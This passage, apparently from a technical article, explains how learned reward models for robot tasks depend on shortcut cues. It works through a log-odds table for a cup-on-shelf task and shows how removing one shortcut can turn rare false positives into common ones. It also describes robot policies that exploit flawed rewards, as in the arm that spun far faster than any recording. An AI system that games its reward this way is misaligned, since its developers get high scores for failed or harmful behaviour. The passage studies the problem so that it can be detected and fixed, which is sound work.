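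The reset also requires a list of the objects that the instruction names, which is hard to make for an instruction like "tidy the table". It also hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a vase that the instruction didn't mention, the reset puts the vase back before Robometer scores the attempt. This did no visible harm in the drawer task, where the share of attempts that pulled the upper drawer further open rose by 4.7 points, compared with 5.0 after training on true completion.

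### When removing one shortcut exposes another

A reward model may rely on several cues at once. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. They observed this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a set of car images in which both the background and a second object correlate with the label.

Alavi shows that errors can increase even if the network gives the remaining shortcuts no more weight than before. In the simplest version of the model, each feature adds or subtracts the logarithm of its odds of being right, and a positive total means "success". Suppose the task is to put a cup on a shelf. In the training data, the cup's position indicates the right label 90% of the time, the gripper's position 95%, and an open gripper 80%, so they add or subtract 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table shows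 the totals for two attempts that fail to put the cup on the shelf.

| Features the model uses | Empty gripper at the shelf, closed | Empty gripper at the shelf, open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | −0.65 (correct) | +2.13 (wrong) |
| Cup and gripper position | +0.74 (wrong) | +0.74 (wrong) |
| Cup and gripper opening | −3.59 (correct) | −0.81 (correct) |

The model originally rejected the first attempt partly because the gripper was closed, which was the wrong reason. A remedy that makes the model ignore the gripper's opening removes that reason, so the model now accepts both attempts. Making it ignore the gripper's position instead would have fixed both errors. In this model, a developer doesn't have to remove every shortcut, as long as the intended feature outweighs the remaining ones combined.

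Alavi proves that, under these assumptions, covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of cues. In simulations, accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicts in 99.4% of cases, and image networks with planted shortcuts showed the predicted pattern.

This guarantee is less useful for a reward. When the score depended on the gripper's opening, a robot that failed could get a high score only by opening its empty gripper at the shelf. With that dependence removed, it only has to reach the shelf. If the robot often reaches the shelf with its gripper closed and seldom opens it, the remedy makes a rare false positive common, and training reinforces common false positives from the start. A classifier's users might never notice this change if pictures of such failures are rare in their data.

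The rule about outweighing the remaining shortcuts also assumes that each cue has only two values, but a robot can push many cues much further. In the reaching task that Tien and colleagues studied, the learned reward gave speed only a small weight, which was harmless until the arm spun much faster than in any recording. Removing the strongest shortcuts first is still sensible, but a weak one can become the strongest when a policy trains on the repaired reward. After each remedy, a developer would therefore have to train a policy again and watch its highest-scoring attempts.
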